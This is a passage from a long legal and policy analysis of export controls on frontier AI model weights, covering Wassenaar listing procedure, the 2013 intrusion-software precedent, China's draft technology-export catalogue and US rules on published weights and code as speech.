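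Opponents usually reply that a general-purpose model is not designed for war, which was a strong legal argument under the State Department's earlier test. That test, which Chan Robles' *Policy on designating and determining defense articles and services* preserves, covered items specifically designed or modified for a military application. A model trained to answer every kind of question would probably not have qualified. The current test is based on the advantage an item provides, and an accompanying note says that the item's intended use after export is not, by itself, a factor. The State Department could therefore list Model E under today's rules even though its developer built it for lawyers and programmers.

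The objection still has force as a policy argument. A munitions listing applies to an item whatever its use, so the hospital in Germany would face the same rules as a foreign air force. This does little harm with fighter jets, because hospitals do not buy them. But nearly all of Model E's customers are civilians, and they would bear most of the burden of a control meant for a few military users. The encryption control broke down partly for this reason, even though encryption, unlike Model E, began as a military technology.

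One answer is to put only the military version on the munitions list. If a contractor fine-tunes Model E to choose targets for a listed drone, the altered weights probably belong on that list already, and the original can stay with Commerce. Supporters of a wider listing can fairly object that a foreign army with the original could cheaply do the same fine-tuning itself. That is a good reason to control the original weights, but not necessarily through the State Department, since Commerce licensing can also keep them from a foreign army.

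## Adding weights to the Wassenaar lists

Both American lists are based on US law, which applies to foreign companies only through rules on re-exports and foreign-made products that other governments resent. Washington would need those rules less if other governments licensed weight exports themselves. Governments usually coordinate such controls through the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose members write its lists into their own law.

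### From proposal to national law

A member state first proposes a new entry. The Experts Group, a committee of technical specialists, works on the wording during the year, and the members vote on it in December at their annual plenary in Vienna. A single objection can block a change. The members keep their deliberations confidential, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement.

The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Basic Documents* (2015) include criteria for choosing dual-use items. An item should be a major or key element in building up military capabilities. Members also consider whether countries outside the arrangement can supply it, whether they can control its export effectively, and whether they can describe it clearly and objectively. Weights are easy to describe objectively, because a list entry can specify the number of operations used in training. They do badly on outside supply, since China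 is not a member and its companies publish strong models. The prospects for effective control are mixed, because few companies hold frontier weights but anyone who obtains them can copy them.

After the vote, each member changes its own law. The EU does this for all its member states at once through its dual-use regulation, which makes Wassenaar standards directly applicable law, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026). The EU process takes most of a year. The *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025) shows that the EU list of November 2025 incorporated the Wassenaar list of December 2024. The changes members agreed in December 2025 reached EU law on 20 November 2026. Norway, which is outside the EU, then copies the EU's list into its own regulations, according to Mondaq's *EU Tightens Controls On Emerging Technologies*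 (2026).

If a government proposed a weights entry early in 2027 and nobody objected, the entry would bind European companies in late 2028. Published Chinese models were six to eight months behind the American frontier in mid-2026. If that gap held, anyone could download models as capable as those that prompted the proposal long before the entry took effect.

### Notices without a veto

The dual-use list has two annexes, for sensitive and very sensitive items, and members must tell each other more about items in them. For ordinary items, members report their refusals in aggregate twice a year. For items in the annexes, they report each refusal and name the buyer, preferably within 30 days and at most within 60. If a member approves a sale that is essentially identical to one that another member refused in the previous three years, it must tell the others within the same time limits.

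If Japan refuses to let a company send frontier weights to a firm in the United Arab Emirates, which is not a Wassenaar member, the firm could still get the same weights from a supplier in Turkey, which is. Japan's refusal does not bind Turkey, and Turkey has 60 days to report its approval. A late notice is still useful for machine tools, because other members can press Turkey to hold back the next shipment or the spare parts, but a buyer of weights needs no further shipments or parts.

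These notices cover only transfers to non-members. Russia is a member, so a sale of weights to a Russian company would not trigger one, although many members ban such sales under their sanctions.

The arrangement has no inspectors or penalties, and under its founding text it will not target any state or impede genuine civil trade. Members disagree about the status of the dual-use list. According to a footnote in the 2014 version of the text, Russia and Ukraine view it as a "reference list" for picking out goods that could help a country make conventional weapons. China could apply to join, but admission also requires consensus, and until China is admitted, nothing the members agree on applies to Chinese developers.

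### What a weights entry would have to say

The existing lists already cover some models. Kolja Brockmann, a researcher at SIPRI, explains that a model can count as software "specially designed or modified" for a listed item, or as technology required to reach a listed level of performance. A model built to guide a listed missile would probably qualify. A general-purpose model would not, so members would have to write an entry for it. With the January 2025 US entry as a starting point, it might say:

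> This entry covers the trained weights of any AI model whose training, including later fine-tuning, used at least 10^26 operations in total. It does not cover weights that anyone may download, or weights made by lightly retraining a downloadable model. Using a model on another party's servers is not a transfer of its weights.

The first sentence sets a threshold, and consensus makes any threshold hard to change. When the United States wrote its entry, the Bureau of Industry and Security did not believe that any existing model met it, according to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* (2025). Countries can agree more easily on a control that affects nobody yet, but an entry written now would almost certainly cover products that companies already sell. It would also become outdated as training runs grew, and any single member could block an increase in the threshold. The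 United States had addressed this problem by exempting closed models that took less computing power than it would take to match the best published one. In a Wassenaar entry, the same clause would let a developer outside the arrangement, probably a Chinese one, end the control in every member state by publishing a strong enough model.

Members could instead define the models by what they can do, for example find and exploit unknown software flaws. That is closer to the military concern. But officials from 42 countries would have to agree on the tests, and a developer would not know whether it needed a licence until it had trained and tested the model.

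Excluding published weights is straightforward because the Wassenaar lists generally exempt software and technology in the public domain. An exemption for lightly retrained versions of published models needs a limit on the extra training. The US entry exempted closed models built on published ones if the extra training took no more than 10^25 operations or 10% of the training total, whichever was higher. A bank could take a published model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, train it further with about 2 × 10^25, and send the result to a foreign branch without a licence. Without this exemption, the bank would need a licence to send its branch a modestly changed version of a model that anyone can download.

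Governments have disagreed most about access, which the last sentence covers. In *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, Andrew Reddie (2026) describes regulators and companies as struggling to define an export when a model stays in the United States but its abilities are available everywhere. The January 2025 rule did not restrict API access, and neither does China's draft, according to Shivam (2026) in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*. The June 2026 directive on Anthropic's models did. If members did not address access, one government could require licences for a chatbot's foreign users while its neighbour required none. Members are most likely to agree on an entry limited to weights, though a foreign army could still open an account and use the model until the developer noticed.

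### The intrusion-software entry of 2013

Wassenaar members have already tried to control software that both attackers and defenders use. In December 2013 they agreed to list tools connected with "intrusion software", roughly, software that gets past a device's defences to extract data or run an outsider's instructions. They were concerned about spyware companies such as Italy's Hacking Team, which sold to governments. Joint comments that the Electronic Frontier Foundation helped to write (EFF, 2015) describe wide-ranging evidence that exports of such technology had helped repressive regimes abuse human rights.

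The members listed the systems and software used to create, deliver or communicate with spyware, and the technology for developing it, but not the spyware itself. A separate entry covered equipment for monitoring internet traffic on a large scale.

Security researchers objected because they do many of the same things. A researcher who finds a flaw in a program often writes code that exploits it, to prove the flaw is real, and sends the code to the program's maker, which may be in another country. Companies also hire testers to break into their networks with tools much like an attacker's. On a broad reading of the controls, the researcher was exporting technology for developing intrusion software and the testers were using controlled products.

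How much this mattered depended on how each country wrote the entry into law. Israel, which is not a member, adopted the rules as soon as the members announced them, and EU states followed at the start of 2015, according to Privacy International's *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements*. The Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a much stricter version in May 2015. The proposal, published in the Federal Register (2015), would have required a licence for exports to every destination except Canada, with almost no licence exceptions available. The bureau would by default have denied licences for any tool that could exploit flaws unknown to the software's maker (zero-days) or hide an intruder's presence (rootkits). It could also have asked applicants for their source code.

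Randy Wheeler, who directed the bureau's Information Technology Control Division, tried to reassure researchers by telling them that finding and studying a flaw was not controlled but developing an exploit was, according to Threatpost. The distinction did not help much, since researchers often study a flaw by writing an exploit for it. Sergey Bratus (2015), a security researcher at Dartmouth College, wrote that the text was still broad and vague after the bureau published answers to questions. EFF pointed out that Britain had implemented the same entry without affecting the reporting of flaws.

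The bureau received almost 300 comments. The criticism was mainly that the entries covered more than the members had intended, that licences would burden ordinary security work, and that the control on technology could cripple research. Cisco, Google, Symantec and other large companies also objected, and the Commerce Department withdrew the proposal in late July 2015, according to eWeek's *Tech Allies Lobby to Keep U.S. Rule From Fettering Security Research*.

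The United States then spent two years persuading the other members to change the entry. In December 2017 they narrowed the control on hardware and software to tools for "command and control" of intrusion software. They also excluded technology that people exchange to report flaws or respond to attacks, and products that only deliver software updates.

In October 2021 the bureau published a rule to apply the entry. A new licence exception lets companies send these tools to most countries without a licence (Federal Register, 2021). The exception does not cover most government buyers in countries of concern or many private buyers in a smaller group of countries. It also does not apply if the exporter has reason to know that someone will use the tool on a system without the system owner's permission. After a further delay, the rule took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the members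 agreed on the entry.

Members could avoid part of this trouble by defining an entry for weights by computing power, because a developer can count operations without deciding whether its product is a weapon. A definition based on hacking ability would revive the old dispute, because the models that are best at finding flaws are also useful to defenders, as critics of the Fable 5 shutdown argued.

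The episode also suggests that members should write the exemptions into the entry from the start. An outside evaluator or a foreign government's testing institute that needs frontier weights to check a model for dangerous abilities is in a similar position to the researcher reporting a flaw. Foreign employees are another group to exempt, because a member could adopt the Wassenaar text without the staff exemption in the January 2025 rule.

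The renegotiation is the most encouraging part of this history, since Russia was a member in 2017 and did not block the changes. But the eight-year delay did less harm to the control on spyware tools than a similar delay would do to a control on weights. Governments were still worried about spyware in 2022, while a frontier model from 2013 would have been of no military interest by then.

### When a member blocks consensus

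Wassenaar governments have since found it harder to agree on controls for new technologies. A European Commission white paper of January 2024 referred to reports that Russia had blocked Wassenaar controls on emerging technologies, according to National Law Review's *EU export control list update* (2026). Several governments responded by adopting the blocked controls nationally, with similar wording. In September 2024 the United States listed quantum computers and some chipmaking equipment, and waived its licence requirement for exports to countries with equivalent controls. The waiver rewards governments that adopt matching controls, and a government outside the group cannot veto them.

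The EU needed a legal workaround because the Commission can add items to the common list only to reflect international commitments that the member states have accepted. In May 2025 the member states accepted such commitments outside the Wassenaar consensus. The Commission then created a "500 series" of EU-only entries, which includes quantum computers and chips with a total processing performance of at least 6,000, far below that of Nvidia's H100. The member states accepted more commitments on 15 April 2026. From 20 November the list also covered some less powerful data-centre chips and more chipmaking equipment.

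The second round took about seven months from commitment to law, so this route is faster than Wassenaar. If member states used it for weights, exporting them to Russia would also be banned, because EU sanctions cover everything on the common list.

A single EU country can act sooner, because Article 9 of the EU's dual-use regulation (2021/821) allows a member state to require licences for unlisted items for reasons of public security or human rights. Article 10 then lets other member states use that national entry to stop particular exports from their own territory. If France listed frontier weights, for example, the Dutch authorities could tell a Dutch company that it needed a licence for a sale that raised the same concern. According to SIPRI, Germany and Spain have used national lists in this way for systems that store surveillance data, which governments had also proposed for control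 at Wassenaar.

The regulation also has a catch-all clause, Article 4, which covers unlisted items that may contribute to nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or that are for a military end use in a country under an arms embargo. National laws refer to it. Bulgaria's, for example, requires a licence for unlisted items whenever the conditions of Article 4, 5, 9 or 10 are met (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026).

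The military part of the clause would cover only some military uses of weights. It defines military end use mainly as building an item into listed military goods, or using it to develop, produce or maintain them. Weights for a missile's guidance system would qualify. Weights for a model that drafts intelligence reports for an embargoed country's general staff probably would not, although this is one of the likelier military uses of a general-purpose model. It is also doubtful that the clause applies to China, because it refers to embargoes that the EU Council, the UN Security Council or the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe has imposed by formal decision, and the EU's embargo on China comes from a 1989 political declaration.

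No government is publicly known to have proposed a weights entry at Wassenaar, though a failed proposal could have gone unreported under the confidentiality rule. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) mentions changes to the entries for lasers, cameras, parachutes and ceramic composites, but does not mention AI. The EU's additions of November 2026 cover chips and other hardware. The United States appears to be the only member that has written a national entry for frontier weights, and it deleted that entry in November 2026, a month before the next scheduled plenary. China proposed its own entry in October, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

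### Whether the Wassenaar route is worth taking

Brockmann comes closest to advocating that weights be added to the Wassenaar lists. He suggests new entries, at Wassenaar or in the EU, for specific sensitive AI technologies such as facial recognition, with technical parameters that would help exporters classify models and training data. He also warns that controlling every widely applicable model would seriously disrupt AI development and trade. His argument therefore supports narrow entries much more than an entry for all models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

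In 2015, the Bureau of Industry and Security argued that common lists put American companies on a level footing with competitors in other member states. The same argument applies to weights. If only the United States licensed them, a Brazilian bank that Washington refused could buy from a developer in another country. An agreed entry would also answer part of a complaint from allies. At the G7 summit in June 2026, President Emmanuel Macron of France warned of the harm if the United States "from one day to the next can turn off the switch" on its models, according to National Law Review. Companies could read a Wassenaar entry in advance, which they could not do with Lutnick's letter, though Macron was not asking for such an entry.

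The main argument against relying on Wassenaar, made in the Commission's white paper, is that one hostile member can block any change to the lists. Other members might object for their own reasons. India, for example, has a vote, and the January 2025 rule would have applied a presumption of denial to any Indian company seeking American weights. Even if every member agreed to list weights, each government could still approve whatever sales it chose.

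Brockmann also points out that states have never codified which military applications of AI are dangerous enough to justify refusing an export. For conventional weapons, Wassenaar members share a non-binding set of questions, including whether the buyer might use the weapons to violate the laws of armed conflict. If frontier model weights were listed, a licensing officer would know that exporting them required a licence but would have no agreed grounds for deciding whether to grant it. The members could draw up such questions for AI without listing any weights, though that would also need Russia's consent.

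Matching national controls are the more realistic option for now. Most developers of closed frontier models are American, so a useful group would need only the United States and the countries where those developers keep copies of their weights. The group could later propose its text to the Wassenaar Arrangement. But the other countries would need a US control to match, and there has not been one since November 2026.

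## China's draft controls on frontier model weights

China, which is outside the Wassenaar Arrangement, published a draft control on frontier weights a month before the United States deleted its own control. On 16 October 2026 the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology issued Announcement 48, which proposes 40 additions to the Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export. Twenty-three concern AI, 12 solar power and five biomedicine. The ministries would ban exports of 14 of them, including six in AI, and require a licence for the other 26.

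The catalogue dates from 2001 and covers civilian technology. Mondaq's *全球监管变局下中国科技企业出海合规*, a 2025 guide for Chinese companies, describes a two-stage procedure for restricted items. A company applies to its provincial commerce department before signing a contract, and the science authorities review the technology. If they agree, the company gets a letter of intent, signs the contract and then applies for the licence. Officials decide case by case and do not publish the results, so it is hard to predict how they would treat a request to export weights.

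*New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), by the law firm Akin, notes that the catalogue is separate from China's system for dual-use and military items. The law behind the dual-use system treats giving a controlled item to a foreign person as an export, according to Mondaq's *AI出海与出口管制*, much as the American deemed-export rule does. The catalogue, by contrast, covers technology that moves from inside China to outside. Under that definition, a French engineer could work with a controlled model's weights in Beijing without her employer needing a licence.

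### What is in force and what is still a draft

The additions to the catalogue are not yet binding. Comments closed on 15 November, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), posted on 3 December, still described them as proposals. In the last revision, the commerce ministry asked for comments on battery technology in January 2025, and the final version, translated in CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), took effect that July. At that pace, the new catalogue would take effect around April 2027.

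A registration duty has applied since the day of the announcement and will last until the revised catalogue takes effect. A company must register on the commerce ministry's online platform before it does any of the following with one of the 40 technologies:

- transfers ownership abroad;
- licenses technology held in China for use abroad, for example by licensing a model's weights;
- lets a foreign entity become the owner or actual controller of technology held in China;
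- makes any other kind of export that the ministry specifies.

Registration, which is not a licence, is also required for exports that have started but not finished. Companies must judge for themselves whether their technology is on the list. *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's guide to the announcement, explains that registration is meant to show the ministry what companies are exporting and to guard against risks.

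The newsletter ChinaTalk found no earlier revision that came with such a duty, and it thinks Beijing is gathering data before deciding what to license. The registration form supports this view. It covers the recipient, the end use, the technology's secrecy grade, and exports made without a contract, which could include publishing a model or sharing code within a corporate group.

The third trigger follows a recent case. In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy Manus, a Chinese start-up that had moved to Singapore and makes AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools). After the commerce ministry looked into the deal, a security review led by China's planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, forced the companies to reverse it. Officials had to use their powers over investment. Until then, according to the 2025 Mondaq guide, local commerce departments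 disagreed about whether buying a company's shares counted as exporting its technology. If the final catalogue keeps the third trigger, a sale like Manus's would need an export licence. Moving to Singapore first would not help much, because sending technology to a foreign affiliate is generally also an export.

### The entry on large models

Besides weights, the draft's entry on a large model's core technology would control key checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training), underlying source code, architecture design, and methods for making training more efficient and the finished model faster. A company that kept its weights in China but taught a foreign partner how to train a similar model could still need a licence.

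A model falls under the entry if it meets any one of three tests:

- its training used at least 10^26 operations;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters, another word for weights;
- it has reached a "global leading" level, which means a place in the world's top ten in public evaluations.

The first test uses the same number as the US rule, so it has the weaknesses already described. Chinese officials had easy access to that rule. A commerce ministry server holds *人工智能扩散框架* (2025), a Chinese translation that the state think tank CCID (赛迪智库) published six days after the US stopped enforcing the original.

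News reports disagree about how these tests relate to "important data", a legal category for information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describes the entry as covering models trained on important data that also have 2 trillion parameters or a top-ten ranking. Shivam treats the data and the technical tests as separate triggers. Shivam's reading is correct, according to Jincheng Tongda & Neal's account of the official annex. The annex bans the export of models trained on "core data", a stricter category, and restricts the export of those trained on important data, whatever their size. The size, compute and ranking tests apply independently of these data rules.

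According to the firm, a model trained on important data is excluded from that entry if anyone can lawfully obtain the data. It is also excluded if it meets all of these conditions: the data make up no more than 0.1% of what the developer used, they do not substantially improve core research abilities in the relevant field, they do not reappear in the model's output, and the developer has taken the necessary security measures. An excluded model can still fall under the entry on core technology. The 0.1% limit is loose if officials measure it by volume of text, since a model trained on 20 trillion words could include 20 billion words of important data. The condition about research abilities is probably harder to meet and to check.

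Developers may also struggle to tell whether they hold important data, because regulators have written detailed criteria for only some industries, with the car industry furthest ahead.

### Access, copies and publication

According to the ministry's question-and-answer note, reproduced in IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), how a model is treated depends on whether restricted technology leaves China. Suppose a developer in Hangzhou has a closed model with 2.4 trillion parameters. A German bank can use it through an API, an app or a website without the developer exporting anything. If the developer runs the model on its own servers in Frankfurt, it has exported the weights but can expect an automatic licence. If the developer installs a copy on the bank's machines, it needs an ordinary licence.

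The note also leaves out lightweight versions that run on a customer's own device, even though the customer then holds the weights. Presumably the ministry thinks the weights of a model small enough for a phone reveal little.

This settles a question from 2025, when Chinese lawyers were unsure how much cross-border access to a model counted as providing technology. Washington took the opposite approach in its June directive on Anthropic. Under China's approach, Fable 5's foreign users would have kept their access. However, the ministry's answer refers to restricted models. A model trained on core data would be in the banned group, and it is unclear from the note whether foreigners could use it through an API.

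The controls would not cover weights that a developer has already published or methods described in academic papers. Publishing new weights would require a licence, but it would be automatic, and the ministry says companies will be able to export almost as soon as they file. The same treatment would apply to data centres that Chinese companies build and run abroad, chips they have made abroad, joint research that uses foreign resources, and work on international standards. The ministry promises further help for members of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China proposed in 2025. Akin notes that officials have not released all the details of these easier procedures.

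The ministry gives the developer's own overseas cloud as an example of a lower-risk arrangement. A company that put a closed model on a foreign provider's servers, such as Amazon's, would be relying on that provider to guard the weights and might need an ordinary licence. Z.ai, a Beijing developer, already offers models through Amazon Web Services, but any whose weights it has published would be exempt.

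The draft is milder than what officials had been considering. In July 2026, The Next Web's *China weighs curbing overseas access to its top AI models* cited a Reuters report that the commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting who outside China could use the country's best models, both closed and open.

### Which Chinese models meet the tests

No released Chinese model had reached 10^26 training operations by 20 October 2026, according to estimates by the research group Epoch AI cited by ChinaTalk. The highest estimate was about 2 × 10^25, a fifth of the threshold. Four released models had at least 2 trillion parameters: Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0, and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max and Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B.

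The two tests give different results because many Chinese developers, who are short of chips, use a design called mixture of experts. The model has a very large number of weights but uses only a small share of them for each token (a word or piece of a word). Training compute depends on the share in use, and a common approximation is

C ≈ 6 × N × T,

where N is the number of active parameters and T is the number of tokens in the training data. Alibaba's naming convention indicates that the last model on the list has 2.4 trillion parameters, of which 95 billion are active. If Alibaba trained it on 30 trillion tokens, an assumed figure, then

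C ≈ 6 × 9.5 × 10^10 × 3 × 10^13 ≈ 1.7 × 10^25.

A model that used all 2.4 trillion parameters for every token would have needed about 4.3 × 10^26 operations to train. The parameter test therefore covers large Chinese models that a compute test misses. A developer can also easily evade the parameter test by stopping at 1.9 trillion parameters.

More models will probably cross the threshold anyway. DeepSeek, Xiaomi, Meituan and Z.ai all have models near or above one trillion parameters, and in September Alibaba announced plans for models of 5 to 10 trillion. ChinaTalk points out that the exemption for public technology gives developers a reason to publish such models before the catalogue becomes final.

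The ranking test is the broadest and the least predictable. The draft refers to mainstream Chinese and foreign testing organisations and large industrial platforms without naming any, and the ranking can measure overall performance, a specialised ability, safety, training efficiency or worldwide usage. Kimi K3's lead on a major coding leaderboard would probably qualify it. A cheap, mediocre model could qualify by being popular. If the ministry accepts figures from OpenRouter, where Chinese models handle most of the text, several of them would probably qualify on usage alone. A developer could also need a licence one month and not the next because a rival's release has pushed its model down to eleventh place.

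Few of these results would stop an export today. Kimi K3 meets at least two of the tests, but Moonshot AI has already published its weights. The entry would matter most for closed models and for successors that their developers have not yet published.

### Defence agents and offensive cyber tools

The draft bans the export of high-performance agents that are specially or mainly for use in critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. An agent that a Chinese company built to plan supply convoys for the army would probably be banned from export. A general office agent that the army also bought would not, because defence would not be its main use. Other agents need an export licence if they reach set levels of accuracy, task success and ability to operate computer systems. The ban does not limit how Chinese forces use defence agents.

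The ministries would ban the export of cyber technology that generates malicious code, adapts it to avoid detection and could be used against the same kinds of sensitive system, if it meets certain technical thresholds. AI that helps people find software vulnerabilities would need a licence instead, since defenders use it too. Offensive and defensive tools are as hard to separate here as they were under Wassenaar's intrusion-software entry, especially when one general-purpose model can both find flaws and write code to exploit them.

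### Beijing's motives

The commerce ministry calls the revision routine and says it is not aimed at any country. Its main public argument for the AI entries is the risk of misuse. In Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, a spokesperson warned that non-state actors could use such technology to attack critical infrastructure and defence systems. That risk explains the cyber entries well but the model entry poorly, because a criminal abroad could still use a restricted model through its API, or download it once the developer had published it under an automatic licence.

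The model entry fits better with protecting Chinese technology. Developers that publish their weights usually keep private the training code and data-processing methods that a competitor would need to build the next model, and the draft covers much of this know-how. Analysts quoted in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) say that China used to depend on imported technology and now exports its own, so it has to prevent core technology from leaking. HK01's *中國禁止出口限制升級針對了誰？* (2026), a Hong Kong commentary, compares AI to solar power, where China's exports of technology and production lines helped foreign competitors grow.

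ChinaTalk also places the model entry mainly under intellectual property, along with chip designs and computing clusters. It puts the entries on training data, cyber capabilities and minority languages under state security, and notes that Xi Jinping linked the two aims in a 2020 speech. The data entries are the clearest security measure, because a model trained on sensitive records can reveal their contents even if the records never leave China.

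A third explanation is bargaining power. 聯合新聞網's *陸收緊AI大模型技術出口 反擊美國封鎖人工智慧晶片*, a Taiwanese news report, presents the draft as retaliation for American chip controls. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules* (2026) suggests that regulators are looking for new leverage as other countries reduce their dependence on Chinese rare earths, though it is discussing solar, drone and tunnelling technology, which the ministry dealt with in the same week. An earlier case involving AI came in 2020, when Beijing restricted exports of recommendation algorithms after the Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless it sold its US business.

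Frontier models currently give Beijing little leverage, because foreigners can download many of the best Chinese ones. The licensing system could create some. If relations with another country worsened, officials could stop granting automatic licences for publication without adding anything to the catalogue. The ministries most likely wanted to protect know-how now and keep that option for later, and used the same announcement to address separate worries about data and cyberattacks.

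### Comparison with the American entry

| Point | US entry 4E091 | China's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Status | In the regulations from January 2025 to November 2026, never enforced | Proposed; registration duty in force since 16 October 2026 |
| What it covers | Weights | Weights, checkpoints, source code, architecture and know-how |
| Which models | At least 10^26 operations, and at least as many as it takes to match the best published model | Any one of 10^26 operations, 2 trillion parameters or a top-ten ranking; separate entries for sensitive training data |
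| Published weights | Not covered | Not covered once public; automatic licence to publish new ones |
| API access | Not restricted | Not restricted for models in the licensing category |
| Developer's own servers abroad | No licence for companies from favoured countries if the site is secure | Licence, which may be automatic |
| Copy for a foreign customer | No licence for secure buyers from 18 destinations; presumption of denial elsewhere | Licence, with easier terms in some cases |
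| Foreign staff at home | Exempt at companies from favoured countries | Apparently outside the catalogue's definition of an export |
| Models trained abroad | Covered if trained on chips subject to US law | Outside the ministry's test unless technology leaves China |

The biggest difference is that China's draft would control a model that meets any one of its conditions, whereas 4E091 required a model to meet both of its conditions. Model D, the hypothetical closed model that fell outside the American control because of an open rival, would still be covered by the Chinese one, because a rival's release doesn't change how many operations were used to train Model D. Model C, which was below the American threshold, would need a Chinese licence if it had 2 trillion parameters or appeared in a qualifying top ten.

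The Chinese ministries have not published a ranking of buyers' home countries like the American one, so a French bank and a Brazilian bank would start from the same position. Neither could know its chances of approval, since the ministries have not said what would lead them to refuse.

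## Published weights and the limits of licensing

China's draft would require a licence, granted automatically, to publish a new frontier model. American export law requires none, because its rules do not cover published files. A US company barred from sending its weights to one foreign customer can therefore legally publish them for anyone to download. The government could close this gap only by requiring a licence to publish, a kind of requirement American courts have long distrusted.

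### The exclusion for published information

Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, unclassified technology or software is not subject to the Export Administration Regulations once someone has made it available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Examples include making it available through public libraries, open conferences and websites that anyone can visit.

An item outside the regulations faces fewer restrictions than one that is covered but needs no licence. An ordinary laptop needs no licence for most destinations, but it is still subject to the regulations, so an American company cannot knowingly sell one to Chinese military intelligence without permission. Once weights are published, the regulations no longer control the file, whoever receives it.

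Weights that anyone can download and pass on clearly meet the definition of "published." Some developers call a model open but approve each applicant or forbid users to share the file, and under the section's wording those weights are not published. It is less clear whether weights count as published when the developer lets people share them but forbids some uses, such as weapons work, because the text mentions only dissemination.

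A developer may charge for published material. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) generally exempted sales to the public only at or below the cost of production and distribution, while the current text covers subscriptions that anyone can buy. But buyers must be free to pass the material on, so few developers could make money by selling weights this way.

The text describes information that someone "has" made available, which could suggest that the upload itself still needs a licence. Older official answers in the Code of Federal Regulations, *15 C.F.R. Supplement No. 1 to Part 734*, reject that reading. According to these answers, the regulations do not cover technology "that is made public by the transaction in question", so a scientist can send a paper on a controlled subject to a foreign journal without a licence. British guidance is stricter. HEECA's *When are items “decontrolled”?*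 (2022), written for universities, warns that an intention to publish does not lift the control and that exporting the material before publication may break the law.

The bureau has made two exceptions. It still controls published encryption software that doesn't meet certain conditions, and files posted online that a 3D printer or computer-controlled machine tool can use directly to make a gun. The exception for gun files dates from January 2020 and is the closest model for a rule on weights, which a server can also load and use directly. The bureau could add a third exception for weights above some threshold.

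Posting those weights would then count as an export. In the late 1990s the bureau treated posting strong encryption software online as an export unless the website took precautions against foreign downloads, such as checking that the user's computer was in the United States or Canada. A similar rule for weights would allow a release to Americans only, but that limit would fail once one of them posted a copy elsewhere.

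The munitions rules also exclude material in the public domain, but the State Department has claimed that people need its approval before putting technical data there. Listing weights as munitions would therefore give the government a basis for stopping their publication and would immediately provoke a constitutional dispute.

### From the developer's servers to the user's

Suppose the Seattle company that trained Model E decides to publish it. While the weights are still on the company's servers, the government can prevent their spread. No list entry has covered them since November 2026, but the bureau could send the company a letter like the one Anthropic received in June. If the company posted the weights anyway, it could argue that publication had taken them outside the regulations. The government would reply that the posting was itself an unlicensed export. The older official answers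 support the company's position, but few executives would want to risk a criminal trial by relying on them.

Next, the company uploads the file to Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. The export rules don't cover copies downloaded from the site. Congress could require such sites to remove a model or check who is downloading it, but a site can delete only its own copy, and a company can release a model without one, as Mistral AI did over BitTorrent.

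Many people pay a company to run an open model for them instead of downloading it. According to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, these hosts range from Amazon and Microsoft to specialists such as Together AI and Fireworks. They can watch for misuse and close accounts, as the developer of a closed model can. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that firms providing access are often best placed to act, and that export controls that fail to achieve their aims should be dropped. ICLE, the law and economics centre that runs that blog, likewise points to cloud services, identity systems and monitoring. This approach would work against a fraudster who rents access by the hour but would do little against an army with its own servers.

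The law still covers help from the company after the release. The ban on unlicensed support for foreign military intelligence still applies to US persons, so an engineer in Seattle would need a licence to help a Chinese military-intelligence unit fine-tune Model E. Anything the company has kept private, such as its training code, also remains subject to the regulations. But a unit with competent engineers could fine-tune the model on its own, using public guides and free software.

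Finally, running a model requires chips, and the bureau's November 2026 rule limits how much computing power Chinese companies can rent abroad. In August 2026 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) said Chinese developers were already using smuggled chips and overseas data centres to get around earlier controls. Even a well-enforced chip rule limits how many copies of a model someone can run but doesn't take away the weights they already have.

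Khawam (2026) similarly argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control once they publish the weights, and that export controls can still work afterwards only at the right chokepoints. Only a control before publication affects who has the model. Controls on hosts, support and chips make it harder to use, mostly for people who lack their own engineers and hardware.

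### Whether code is speech

Under the First Amendment to the US Constitution, courts presume that a prior restraint on speech is unconstitutional. A prior restraint is a rule that forbids publication in advance or requires people to get permission first. If model weights are speech, requiring a licence to publish them would be a prior restraint. No court has decided whether weights are speech, so lawyers argue from cases about other kinds of files.

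The first of these cases arose from the encryption controls, when Daniel Bernstein, a student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle. According to SAN's *The US has classified code as weapons before*, the rules required him to register as an arms dealer and obtain a licence. In 1996 a federal district judge held that source code is speech. Later that year the judge held that the munitions licensing scheme was an unlawful prior restraint because it set no deadline for decisions and gave applicants no prompt hearing in court.

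In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed by two votes to one. It reasoned that cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to one another, much as mathematicians use equations. It did not decide whether object code, the version that computers run, has the same protection. The full court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules first and the rehearing never took place. The opinion is still often quoted, but it is not binding. SAN credits the 1996 ruling with pushing President Clinton to move encryption off the munitions list, though lost sales were also pushing him to do so.

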